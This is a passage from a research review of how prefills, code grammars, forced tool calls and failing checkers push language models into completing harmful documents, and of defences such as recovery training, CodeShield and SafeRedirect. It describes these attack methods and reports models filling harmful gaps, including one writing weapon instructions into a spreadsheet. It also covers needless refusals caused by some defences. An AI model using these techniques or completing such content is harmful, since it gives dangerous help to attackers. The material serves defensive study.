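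A model's size is a poor guide to how well it resists harmful requests. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that larger GPT-OSS models resisted its conversational attack better than smaller ones. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of tool use, the same Llama model made unsafe calls in response to 23% of requests refused in chat, less than half the rate for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. In *PhantomFill*, the smallest and largest Claude models usually refused to fill in the required fields, while the middle one usually complied.

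Most plausibly, capability raises the first factor in the formula, the ability to do the task, and training determines the second. As models improve, fewer documents are too difficult for them to complete, and whether they decline depends more on their training. A failure rate that rises across generations is therefore not by itself evidence that a document being unfinished has more effect on newer models.

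### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of being unfinished, researchers could take each harmful request and write it in every combination of three features:

- format: prose, a table or code
- state: finished, with a question about the missing content, or unfinished, with a gap where that content belongs
- purpose: none stated, or a plausible professional one

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of each request. All of them should include the same harmful details, in equally plain language, and let the model answer however it likes. Write R for the share of harmful answers. The effect of the gap in format f with purpose p is then

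G(f, p) = R(f, unfinished, p) − R(f, finished, p)

The continuation view is right only if G is positive in prose as well as in code and tables. The coverage view is right only if R is higher in code and tables than in prose, even when nothing is missing. If G is positive only when there is a plausible purpose, models are probably treating the gap as part of a legitimate job.

To test the task-pressure view, researchers could run the unfinished versions again, once letting the model leave the gap empty and once with a check that rejects empty gaps. If the view is right, harmful answers should be much more common with the check. If they were just as common when the gap was optional, pressure to finish would be a poor explanation.

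Each version also needs a harmless twin, with the same structure but innocuous missing content. The twins would show whether a model can do the task at all, which is essential for comparing weak and strong models, and whether a model that refuses the harmful version refuses everything in that format. The judge should see only the text the model wrote, without the code or table layout, so that the judge's errors don't vary with the format.

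Cartagena and Teixeira ran a larger crossed experiment that combined six subject areas, several scenarios, three system prompts and two wordings of each request, which gave 17,420 usable results on tool calls. Changing only the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. An experiment on gaps should therefore use several wordings of every version, because the effect of a single phrase could easily outweigh the effect of the gap.

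It would also need many more requests than most of these studies used. The key question is often whether the gap matters more in one format than another, for example

G(code, p) − G(prose, p)

This combines four success rates, each with its own sampling error. If the rates are around 30% and the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 50 requests, 10 with 300 and 6 with 1,000. Using the same requests in every version should reduce these margins somewhat, but 50 requests would still be too few to detect any but a very large difference.

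## Does training to refuse carry over to new formats?

If models complete harmful documents because they continue whatever has been started, they need practice at stopping midway. If they never learned to refuse in code and tables, they need safety examples in those formats. If training rewards finishing more than refusing, developers need to change the reward. Researchers have tried practice at stopping and safety examples in code, mostly on small open-weight models, and the results only partly match these predictions. They have done much less to test reward changes directly.

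### Practice at stopping midway

Qi and colleagues tested this remedy in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose refusal training had mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer. They built 256 "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer, and a refusal that interrupts it, even mid-sentence.

They then trained the model to minimise

L = 0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y | x′)]

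The first part makes a refusal more likely after the first k tokens of a harmful answer. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second part pairs harmless instructions x′ with the model's earlier answers y, so that the model's behaviour on ordinary requests changes as little as possible.

The table shows how often the model produced harmful content after a prefill:

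| Tokens of a harmful answer already written | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when the model wrote the harmful opening itself. Attacks that search for a string of text that triggers an agreeable opening succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%. Repeated sampling with varied settings succeeded 11% of the time, down from 55%.

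Training on 256 examples was enough to teach the model to stop partway, although on the continuation view this should be hard to learn because it goes against what the model learned from ordinary text. The tendency to continue may therefore be strong by default but fairly easy to train against. However, the test closely resembled the training. Both placed harmful text at the start of the model's answer, and the longest test prefill, 40 tokens, was well within the range used in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would also stop halfway through a table or a code file.

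#### The cost in needless refusals

Qi and colleagues measured usefulness by having a judge compare the model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The model's win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But ordinary instructions include few requests that sound dangerous and aren't, and a model that has learned to stop whenever something looks harmful is most likely to make mistakes on those.

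*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested recovery training on five models and included 50 harmless requests of this kind. The table gives the share that each model answered, along with the results for the paper's own method:

| Model | Original | After recovery training | After fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 92% |
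| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 96% |

After recovery training, three of the five models refused most of the harmless requests. Llama 3 8B's score on a test of conversation quality also fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Gemma 2 9B still answered every harmless request, but the average success rate of six attacks fell only from 48% to 40%. For Qwen2.5 14B, attack success fell from 29% to 9% with no increase in needless refusals. The researchers used the recommended settings for recovery training, and tuning them to each model might have given better results. Still, the side effects that Qi and colleagues reported were small partly because of what they measured.

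### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Fail-closed alignment responds to a different weakness. Many models stop refusing when a single direction is removed from their internal activations, and many attacks work partly by weakening that direction. The name comes from engineering, where a system that fails closed denies access when part of it breaks.

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction that the model currently relies on to refuse. They remove it from the activations h, together with all the directions from earlier rounds:

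h ← h − Q Qᵀ h

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, so the subtraction removes every component along those directions. The researchers trained the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests with those directions removed, which it could do only by developing another way to refuse. They also trained it, with nothing removed, to keep its original predictions on 4,700 harmless requests. They repeated this for ten rounds and kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests.

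The model is therefore trained to give an ordinary refusal from the first word of its answer. No example shows it stopping midway, so a prefill tests whether more robust refusal carries over to a position where the model was never trained to refuse.

Training to refuse carried over in part, on average. Across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. That average doesn't describe any of the models well, because Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, which means the other four averaged only about 6%.

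Llama 3 8B also resisted prompt-based attacks best of the five models, with an average attack success rate of 0.5% after training. It had learned to refuse very reliably when it began its own answer, but this gave it little protection when someone else had begun the answer. For this model at least, stopping midway seems to be a skill that has to be learned separately. It is unclear why the other models acquired some of that skill without practice. The paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefills.

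On most models, the side effects were smaller than those of recovery training. Conversation scores fell by at most half a point out of 10. Needless refusals fell slightly for Qwen2.5 14B but rose a good deal for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

### Treating every position as the start of an answer

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, adapted it to prefills. They first record the probabilities p that the original model gives to the first token of its answer when there is no prefill. For a harmful request, these usually favour a word that opens a refusal. They then add a prefill of n tokens and compare p with the probabilities q_t that the model in training gives at each position t along it:

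L = (1/n) × Σ KL(p ‖ q_t)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Minimising L teaches the model to behave at every point in the prefill as if it were about to begin its answer, so it reuses refusal training that already works. Struppek and colleagues had found that prefilled models often refused when they reached the next place where an answer starts. Consistency training in effect turns every position into such a place. A small additional term trains the model on ordinary refusals so that it doesn't learn to comply in both conditions.

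The measure of success was how much a prefill raised the rate of compliance. Before training, it raised the rate by 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points for Gemma 3 27B. After training, it made no difference for either model. A model that complied equally often with and without the prefill would also score zero, so this result doesn't rule out harmful answers. The test also had only 50 requests, so even if none of the attacks succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

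Gautam and colleagues also tried three versions of the training that match the model's internal states instead of its output. These versions compare activations or attention patterns over the user's request, which are the same whether or not a prefill follows. Kwon's probe readings were identical for the same reason. The comparison therefore gave the model almost nothing to learn from. One version left Llama about as vulnerable as before and made Gemma much more vulnerable, raising the effect of a prefill from 36 to 80 points.

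Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 59.4% to 58.6% after the successful training. That test doesn't measure whether the model still continues a harmless prefill, such as the start of a JSON field that a developer supplied. This ability is the one most at risk, because the training teaches a model to start over.

#### Does training against one attack help with another?

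Gautam and colleagues report that training Gemma against jailbreak prompts reduced the effect of prefills from 52 to 34 points, although the training included no prefills. Training Gemma not to agree with a user's mistaken suggestions had the same result.

This would be encouraging evidence that resistance carries over, but Gemma's starting figure of 52 points is doubtful. The paper's detailed results on prefills list 52 as Llama's figure and 36 as Gemma's. The two comparisons may have used different requests, which would explain the discrepancy. But if Gemma started at 36, the improvement almost disappears.

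### Restoring refusal while the model runs

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, leave the model's parameters as they are and change its activations while it runs, so there is no training signal at all. Their software reads two signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before any prefill. One measures how strongly the activations point towards words of refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the other does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both scores are relative to the average for harmless requests. If they are high enough, the software sets a target for the refusal signal:

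target = ρ × the larger of the refusal score and the harm score

The constant ρ was 2 or 3, depending on the model. As the model reads the prefill and writes its answer, the software strengthens the refusal signal whenever it falls too low.

The method is based on the finding that both signals weaken as a prefill gets longer, but only the refusal signal falls to the level measured for harmless requests. This agrees with Kwon's evidence that a prefilled model lacks the start of a refusal more than it lacks information about harm.

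Yang and colleagues tested three sets of harmful requests. On the three models in their main results, the attack success rates were:

| | No defence | With J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Short prefill | 54–89% | 0–3.8% |
| 500-token prefill | 83–94% | 0–2.5% |

The long prefills are much longer than those in the other studies. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did less well, and long prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of one set of requests. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about five percentage points, and scores on math problems stayed close to those of the unmodified models.

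As a control, the researchers strengthened random directions by the same rule. On three of the four models, short prefills still succeeded 35% to 50% of the time, so the choice of direction mattered. On Gemma 4, random directions worked almost as well as the refusal signal, so the result for that model is poor evidence that restoring refusal stopped the harmful answers.

The people who can most easily write a prefill are those who run an open-weight model themselves, and they can leave J-Anchor out. It could help a company that hosts a model for others and accepts prefills, but the software decides whether to act based on the request, and all the test requests were openly harmful. A code file whose harmful requirement emerges only once the model starts filling a gap might never trigger the defence. The tests for needless refusals also had no prefills, so, as with consistency training, the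 effect on developers who use prefills for harmless formatting is unknown.

### Training on some unfinished sentences but not others

The least successful attempt to teach models to stop came from Kim and colleagues, who had found that small models often finish a harmful sentence before refusing. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests, each followed by an immediate refusal. The requests ended in only three ways: with a bare comma, a phrase introducing an example, or a phrase that starts to name a method.

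They then tested the model on different questions, using the three trained endings and others it hadn't seen. Of the trained endings, only the methodological one became clearly safer. With the other two, the rate of harmful answers and the delay before refusing changed little. Of the untrained endings, the one that opens a numbered step also improved. According to the main text, most of the rest became more vulnerable, but the caption to the results describes marginal shifts, "with several cases exhibiting a deterioration". Either way, training on some endings gave little or no protection against most others.

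The training reduced harmful answers to complete questions more than to the unfinished ones it had targeted. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between refusing abruptly and the model's tendency to write coherent text, which fits the continuation view. They propose that results varied across endings because the model learned to react to a distinctive phrase. The methodological ending is unusual enough to serve as a cue, whereas commas and examples appear in many harmless sentences.

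The same training made Qwen3-4B give harmful answers more often and lowered the quality of its text, although when it did refuse, it refused sooner. Kim and colleagues suggest that the blunt style of refusal conflicted with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret requests safely. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training Qwen on refusals in its own style.

Recovery training had worked far better with about a quarter as many examples. The experiments differed in several ways, including the models, the placement of the harmful text and the data used to preserve normal behaviour. The most suggestive difference is how much the endings of the harmful text varied. Qi and colleagues cut off harmful answers at random points across 100 positions, so the model could not rely on a particular phrase to recognise when to stop. Kim and colleagues used only three endings, which made that shortcut much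 easier to learn. If that explains the failure, training on dozens of endings might work. Researchers could test this with little compute by training on three endings and testing on six others, then repeating the experiment with a wider range of training endings.

### Safety examples written in code

The best test of the coverage view's remedy is CodeShield, the training method that Zhang and colleagues designed for cases where grammar-constrained decoding forces a model to answer in code. It teaches a ranking of three kinds of response to a malicious request:

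refusal in prose > harmless code > harmful code

The model should refuse in words unless it can write only code. In that case, it should write a program unrelated to the request. The researchers call such a program "honeypot code".

They built the training data in four steps:

1. They collected 2,000 requests for malicious code and had another model write a prose refusal for each.
2. They had the model they were training answer each request under a Python grammar, which supplied the examples of harmful code.
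3. For each request, they picked five programs at random from a large collection of ordinary code.
4. They paired each of these programs with the refusal, marking the refusal as better, and with the harmful code, marking the ordinary program as better.

This gives ten pairs for each request, or 20,000 in all. The researchers also included 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's coding ability.

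#### How the preferences change the model

The training objective is direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same request x, it minimises

L = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

where

s(y) = β × log [ P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ]

The score s(y) is positive if training has made answer y more likely than it was in the original model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The constant β sets the scale, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

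When a grammar rules out prose, the risk depends on the ratio of the probability of harmful code to that of harmless code, not on how often the model would have refused. Teaching a model to prefer refusals to harmful code may lower that ratio, but only as a side effect, whereas CodeShield trains the model to lower it directly.

#### Why varied code works better than a template

Teaching the model one safe program, such as the do-nothing program that GPT-5 often wrote, would be simpler but easier to block. When Zhang and colleagues changed the grammar to exclude such programs, GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often. Random programs have no single construction in common, so a grammar that ruled them all out would also rule out much of the code that a malicious program needs.

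The researchers tested this reasoning by having another model revise the grammar up to ten times for each request, each time trying to exclude the harmless code it had just seen. Harmful answers remained fairly rare. The highest rate was 12.6%, for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of requests, up from 7.9% with the ordinary grammar. On the other set, the same model's rate rose from 3.3% to 8.6%. The test probably understates the risk somewhat, because it counted only the answer from the final round, while a real attacker could keep the most harmful answer from any round.

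Using more random programs for each request also lowered the rate of harmful answers and barely affected coding ability. This is further evidence that variety matters, although more programs also meant more training pairs.

#### What the training achieved

The table gives the rates of harmful answers before and after CodeShield, averaged over two sets of requests. The last column gives the share of ordinary programming problems that the model solved on the first try.

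| Model | Free to write anything | Code only | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% → 2% | 83% → 6% | 69% → 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 5% | 67% → 8% | 54% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 23% | 84% → 6% | 49% → 52% |

These large improvements support the coverage view's prediction. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could write only code, refusal training in prose had left it almost as dangerous as before. Most of the problem disappeared once its training included safe behaviour in code.

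Training can also carry over poorly from code to free text. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers about four times as often when it could write freely as when it had to write code. It had evidently learned how to respond when a grammar restricted its output better than it had learned to refuse.

Llama 3 8B's score on the programming problems fell by seven percentage points, a drop Zhang and colleagues consider acceptable. Training it on prose refusals alone had lowered the score slightly more, so the harmless code doesn't seem to have caused the drop. The programming problems don't test for one likely drawback. If the model mistakes a security researcher's legitimate request for an attack, it may supply a valid program that does something else, with no indication that it has declined.

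The tests used a Python grammar, so it remains unknown whether a model trained this way would also write harmless content in a JSON form or a table. Each test also involved only one answer. In the workflows that Wu and colleagues built, safe substitutes seldom passed the checker, and an unrelated program would fail the same kind of check. CodeShield gives a model a safe response in code, but nobody has shown that the model would keep giving that response after several error messages.

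### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced another approach, safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older refusal training taught a model to decide whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training grades what the model writes. An answer that breaks the safety rules loses reward according to how serious the violation is, and an answer that stays within them earns more reward the more it helps. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative also counts as some help. In its simplest form, the reward is a product of two scores between 0 and 1:

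reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks about a dangerous chemical process, and each response's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety. Using invented numbers, full instructions might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, and a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which makes it the best choice.

In principle, this approach should suit half-finished documents better than a stock refusal. The grade doesn't depend on whether the answer contains an apology, so a model could earn a good reward by completing the harmless rows of a table and leaving the dangerous one empty, without adding a sentence that doesn't belong in the document. The model can also get credit for recognising harm that appears only as it writes, which judging the request alone would miss.

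Reinforcement learning can only grade the answers a model produces in training. If none of the training tasks involve forms or code with gaps that would be harmful to fill, the method has the same coverage problem as ordinary refusal training. The grader also has to detect the harm in those formats.

OpenAI's published comparisons covered answers in conversation. Zhang and colleagues provide an indirect test on code, because GPT-5 was one of the models they tested. Forcing GPT-5 to write code raised its rate of harmful answers by less than for any other commercially hosted model. On one of the two sets of requests, the judge found something harmful in 32% of GPT-5's unrestricted answers, but only 4% would have done what the user asked. When the grammar forced GPT-5 to write code, these figures were 50% and 19%.

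If safe completions worked, a model might often touch on a harmful subject but rarely deliver what the user wanted. But MiniMax-M2.7, from another developer, had a similar gap between the two rates on the same requests, at 20% and 3%, so the gap may reflect the requests or the judge more than OpenAI's training. The later GPT-5.2 also supplied harmful content in most of the workflows that Wu and colleagues used for their main comparison. This suggests that judging outputs hadn't solved the problem by then, though it doesn't show that the method made no difference. To measure its effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, one on refusals and one on safe completions, and ask both to fill the same harmful gaps in prose, tables and code.

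### Rewarding an agent for stopping

If task pressure is the cause, practice at stopping and refusal examples in code won't help much as long as the model is rewarded only when a task passes its checks. The remedy would be to reward justified refusals as well.

The simple training rule described earlier compares the reward r for each attempt with the average r̄ for the same task, so that A = r − r̄. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task requires harmful content. An agent supplies it in 70% of attempts, declines in 10%, and fails for some other reason in 20%. If only passing the check earns a reward, the average is 0.7:

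| What the agent does | A, rewarding only a pass | A, rewarding only a justified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the content | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Declines and explains why | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Fails for another reason | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |

Under the changed reward, declining is the only behaviour that training makes more likely.

The developer can't reward stopping on every task. Suppose finishing a task earned a reward of 1, failing earned 0, and reporting the task as impossible always earned d. An agent with a chance p of finishing would then do better to give up whenever p < d. If d were 0.5, it would learn to abandon every task it expected to fail more often than not, including harmless ones. Training therefore needs tasks that the agent should finish and similar ones that it should not, with a grader that can tell them apart. The harmless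 tasks should be just as difficult and have the same kind of gap, or the agent might learn to stop whenever it sees an empty field.

OpenAI reported that agents running GPT-6 Astra stayed within their authorised target better than agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that training can change this kind of behaviour. But the two models probably differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a reward for stopping.

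#### Staying calm after repeated rejection

One experiment by Gautam and colleagues comes closer to the pressure of a failing check, although it took place in conversation. They told Gemma 3 27B up to twenty times in a row that its answer was wrong, without explaining why. By the last turn, a judge model rated 62% of its responses to everyday requests and 89% of its responses to maths puzzles as showing high distress. Both rates fell to zero after the researchers trained it to answer after repeated rejection as it would have answered at first.

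The effect of this on refusal is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that the success rate of attacks using harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, and explains that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, even when it should refuse. The appendix gives the same two figures as refusal rates, which would mean the model became much safer.

The appendix is more likely to be right, since its discussion of the other training methods treats the figures as refusals throughout. If so, teaching a model not to change its behaviour under repeated rejection may also have strengthened its refusals. Some of the gain came from additional training of any kind, since training on ordinary instructions alone raised the refusal rate to 65%. A natural next test is a coding agent whose checker keeps rejecting a safe answer, because models most often gave up on safe substitutes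 in that situation.

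## Interfaces that leave room to refuse

The software around a model determines which answers it can give, regardless of which ones training has made likely. A company that hosts a model can therefore make refusal easier without retraining it, by stopping customers from writing the start of an answer, letting a refusal override a required format, or telling the model that it may leave a task unfinished.

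### The end of prefill at Anthropic

Anthropic used to recommend prefills to developers. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which was online in 2025, suggested them for skipping introductions, producing JSON and keeping Claude in character during role-play. For example, starting the answer with an opening brace made Claude go straight to the JSON. According to another version of the guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, prefills did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

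Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefills, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* reported that a request containing one returns an error. The same is true of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. In October, Anthropic warned that prefills written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could cause errors on Haiku 5.5, which implies that the older model still accepted them.

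The notice for Opus 4.6 gives no reason for the change. Prefill attacks are an obvious possibility, but prefills also fit poorly with models that reason before answering. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a related restriction, in which newer models reject requests that return Claude's earlier reasoning after someone has edited the conversation before it. People use such edits to extract the reasoning and train other models on it. The explanation does not mention prefills.

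Claude now writes the first token of its own answer, where refusal training is usually strongest. This should help most with a model like the larger Qwen3-2507 Instruct, which rarely failed to refuse unless someone else began its answer. It helps much less when the half-finished text is a table in a user's message or a code file that an agent opens.

Developers who used prefills to get JSON can instead use structured outputs, where software enforces a schema. A schema also restricts how the answer begins, since a JSON object has to start with a brace and a field name. However, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* specifies that this restriction does not apply to Claude's thinking, so Claude can assess the request in its own words before it starts the answer. Doing this seemed to protect OpenAI's GPT-OSS models from most prefills.

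### The end of forced tool calls

Developers also used to be able to require Claude to call a tool, either a particular one or any of those available. A forced call limits refusal much as a code grammar does, because the model can't reply in words. At best, it can fill the tool's fields with harmless values.

Anthropic ended forced tool calls for Claude Fable 5.1 and then for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all in September 2026. Fable 5 accepted them, but Fable 5.1 returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic suggests asking for the call in the prompt instead and turning on strict checking of its fields. If Claude makes the call, the fields will match the schema, but Claude can also answer in text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives similar advice.

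These notices don't give a safety reason either. LiteLLM makes software that connects programs to many different models, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* points out that a forced call would skip Claude's reasoning, which is always on in Fable 5.1. That can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning was also always on in Fable 5, which accepted forced calls. The notices also don't report refusal rates before and after the change, so the case for a safety benefit rests on the experiments with prefills and grammars, which used other models.

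### What a program receives when a model refuses

If every answer has to fit a schema, a refusal has to go in one of the schema's fields. A model that must fill in a customer's name might write "I can't help with that" in the name field, and the program would store it as a name. OpenAI and Anthropic both avoid this by allowing refusals that don't fit the schema.

*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* promised that, for safety, OpenAI's feature would "still allow the model to refuse an unsafe request". The current guide, *Structured Outputs*, confirms that a refusal need not follow the schema. Suppose a program sends a user's message and asks for three fields. If the model answers, the program receives JSON with the three values. If the model refuses, the response has a separate "refusal" field containing the model's explanation. In OpenAI's Responses interface, the refusal is instead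 an item with its own type.

The program should check for a refusal before it reads the data. It should also check why the output ended, because the JSON may be incomplete if the model reached a token limit or a content filter stopped the output.

Anthropic labels every response with a stop reason, which records why the output ended. After a refusal, the stop reason is "refusal", and the text may not match the schema because the refusal message "takes precedence over schema constraints".

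Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a refusal still carries the ordinary status code for success. A program that checks only for errors would treat the refusal as an answer, then either fail to read it or store a fragment. A refusal can also arrive after part of an answer. The response names the policy area involved, such as cybersecurity.

#### Who is refusing

Anthropic's two guides differ on where these refusals come from. The guide to streaming says the "refusal" label appears when a classifier, a separate safety program, stops the answer, and that Claude's own refusals are returned as ordinary text. The guide to structured outputs says a program gets the label when Claude refuses, without distinguishing the two cases.

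When output must follow a schema and only the classifier can override it, Claude has no way to refuse in words if the classifier misses the harm. It would have to decline within the schema, for example by leaving a text field empty.

#### A way out that the model would use

Allowing some form of refusal is not enough if the model rarely uses that form. In the invented example used earlier for code grammars, a model refused in prose 97% of the time, wrote harmless code 1% of the time and wrote harmful code 2% of the time. Suppose the software also accepts one kind of refusal, which the model would choose with probability r. The chance of harmful code is then

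0.02 / (0.03 + r)

If the software accepts ordinary prose refusals, r is 0.97 and the chance is 2%. If it accepts only an unfamiliar code that the model would write 0.1% of the time, the chance is about 65%, barely lower than the two thirds when the model has no way to refuse. The model would need training or clear instructions to use the code.

Harmless requests raise the same problem. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI's schemas make every field required, but a developer can allow a field to be null and tell the model when to leave it empty. Even then, the model may fill the field anyway, like the open-weight models in *PhantomFill* that almost never chose "insufficient evidence".

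When a Claude model refuses a request, Anthropic recommends that the program send it to a different Claude model, since the same one will usually refuse again. This helps when a classifier has blocked something harmless. But harmful requests are retried too, and they succeed if either model complies.

### An instruction that permits failure

*SafeRedirect* (April 2026) tested a way to let the model refuse using only the system prompt. It starts from Wu and colleagues' tasks, in which a program reports an error until the model supplies harmful content. The paper argues that these tasks present the model with only two options, fixing the error or leaving the task incomplete, and that its training strongly favours the first. A general reminder to be safe doesn't change those options. SafeRedirect adds a third by making refusal a small task that the model can complete.

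When a coding or testing task calls for harmful content, the instruction is for the model to let the test fail, give a fixed one-word refusal and leave the gaps unfilled.

The researchers tried it on seven models with three of the tasks and 100 harmful requests per task. For comparison, they used the same general safety reminder as Wu and colleagues, and they too counted only the top grade for harmfulness as unsafe. The table shows the average unsafe rate over the three tasks:

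| Model | No instruction | General reminder | SafeRedirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 50% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82% | 76% | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 91% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 54% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 58% | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 69% | 59% | 27% |
| Average | 71% | 55% | 8% |

SafeRedirect did better than the reminder on every model, usually by a wide margin. The reminder's effect also varied by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave unsafe answers 80% of the time with the reminder on one task, but only 23% on another.

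#### What makes the instruction work

These results fit the task-pressure view, but the instruction differs from the reminder in more than its permission to fail. It also names the kind of task and forbids the content outright. To separate these parts, the researchers removed or changed one at a time on three models:

| Instruction | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 69% | 82% |
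| Full instruction | 4% | 27% | 3% |
| No permission to fail | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| No fixed refusal | 82% | 40% | 3% |
| No order to leave the gaps alone | 3% | 50% | 23% |
| Only a general description of harmful tasks | 90% | 50% | 15% |

Without the permission to fail, the instruction still lowered the unsafe rate by 29 to 63 percentage points. Adding the permission lowered it by a further 14 to 45 points, but on MiniMax and Kimi the specific ban accounted for most of the reduction. The effect of permission may be larger than measured, because an order to refuse and leave the gaps alone already implies that the test is allowed to fail.

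The last row is harder to explain by task pressure alone. That version kept the permission to fail and replaced only the detailed list of situations with a general mention of harmful content, yet this removed almost all of the protection on Grok. Grok may have seen the examples as legitimate test data, so an instruction about harmful content did not seem to apply. However, a similar instruction to check for safety first worked well when the task was to translate openly hateful text.

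SafeRedirect's lead over the reminder was much smaller or absent against three other kinds of attack on Grok. An attack that flips letters or words succeeded 33% of the time with SafeRedirect and 43% with the reminder. One that inserts earlier dialogue succeeded 31% of the time with SafeRedirect and 33% with the reminder. The reminder did slightly better against Ren and colleagues' code-completion attack, lowering the success rate from 48% to 17%, while SafeRedirect lowered it to 21%.

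#### Costs and untested cases

The researchers' stated goal was a defence that leaves harmless work unchanged, but they did not test any harmless tasks. A model that refused everything in these formats would therefore get a perfect score in the experiment. This is a serious gap because the instruction covers "harmful, toxic, or anomalous content". Taken literally, it would make a model refuse to write unusual temperature readings for testing a faulty-sensor detector, or realistic insults for testing a toxic-comment classifier.

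All the tests used a single prompt, so they don't show what happens when an agent works through repeated errors, where the general reminder stopped helping Claude Sonnet 4.5. SafeRedirect might work better there because it tells the model what to do about the error, but that needs testing. The paper also leaves open whether attackers could design tasks that avoid the instruction's wording.

### Checking the request, the message and the file

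Separate safety software can check for harm even when the model does not refuse, but only in the text it reads. Write an agent's run as

x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_n, o_n, m

Here x is the user's request, each a is an action such as writing to a file, each o is the result the software returns, and m is the final message. One check might cover x and another m. If the agent writes harmful text into a file at a_2, both checks can miss it, because x is a request for a finished program and m is a report that the tests pass.

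*SafeRedirect* reports that in Wu and colleagues' tests, four defences that act on the request, including OpenAI's moderation tool, failed every time. The paper's explanation, that the prompts contain nothing openly harmful, isn't quite right, because its own example includes a data file with an openly harmful question. The defences may have missed such questions because the surrounding material was ordinary code.

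In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a check of this kind called "inference hooks", which hold each prompt from a company's staff until the company's security server approves it. They can stop an openly harmful request before Claude writes anything. But like Kwon's probe of the request, they run too early to detect harm that first appears in the model's work.

The final message can also be misleading. Cartagena and Teixeira saw cases where a model attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused. Checking only the final messages would have missed these attempts.

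In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 was also more open to misuse in some computer-use settings. Neither article covers whether a safety check would have caught the instructions.

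#### What reading the file adds

A check on the saved file covers the text as the user will receive it. An agent may fill in a table one row at a time, so that no single action contains much harmful content even though the finished table clearly does. Comparing the file before and after the run shows what the agent added, which matters when a moderator's file was already full of abusive comments.

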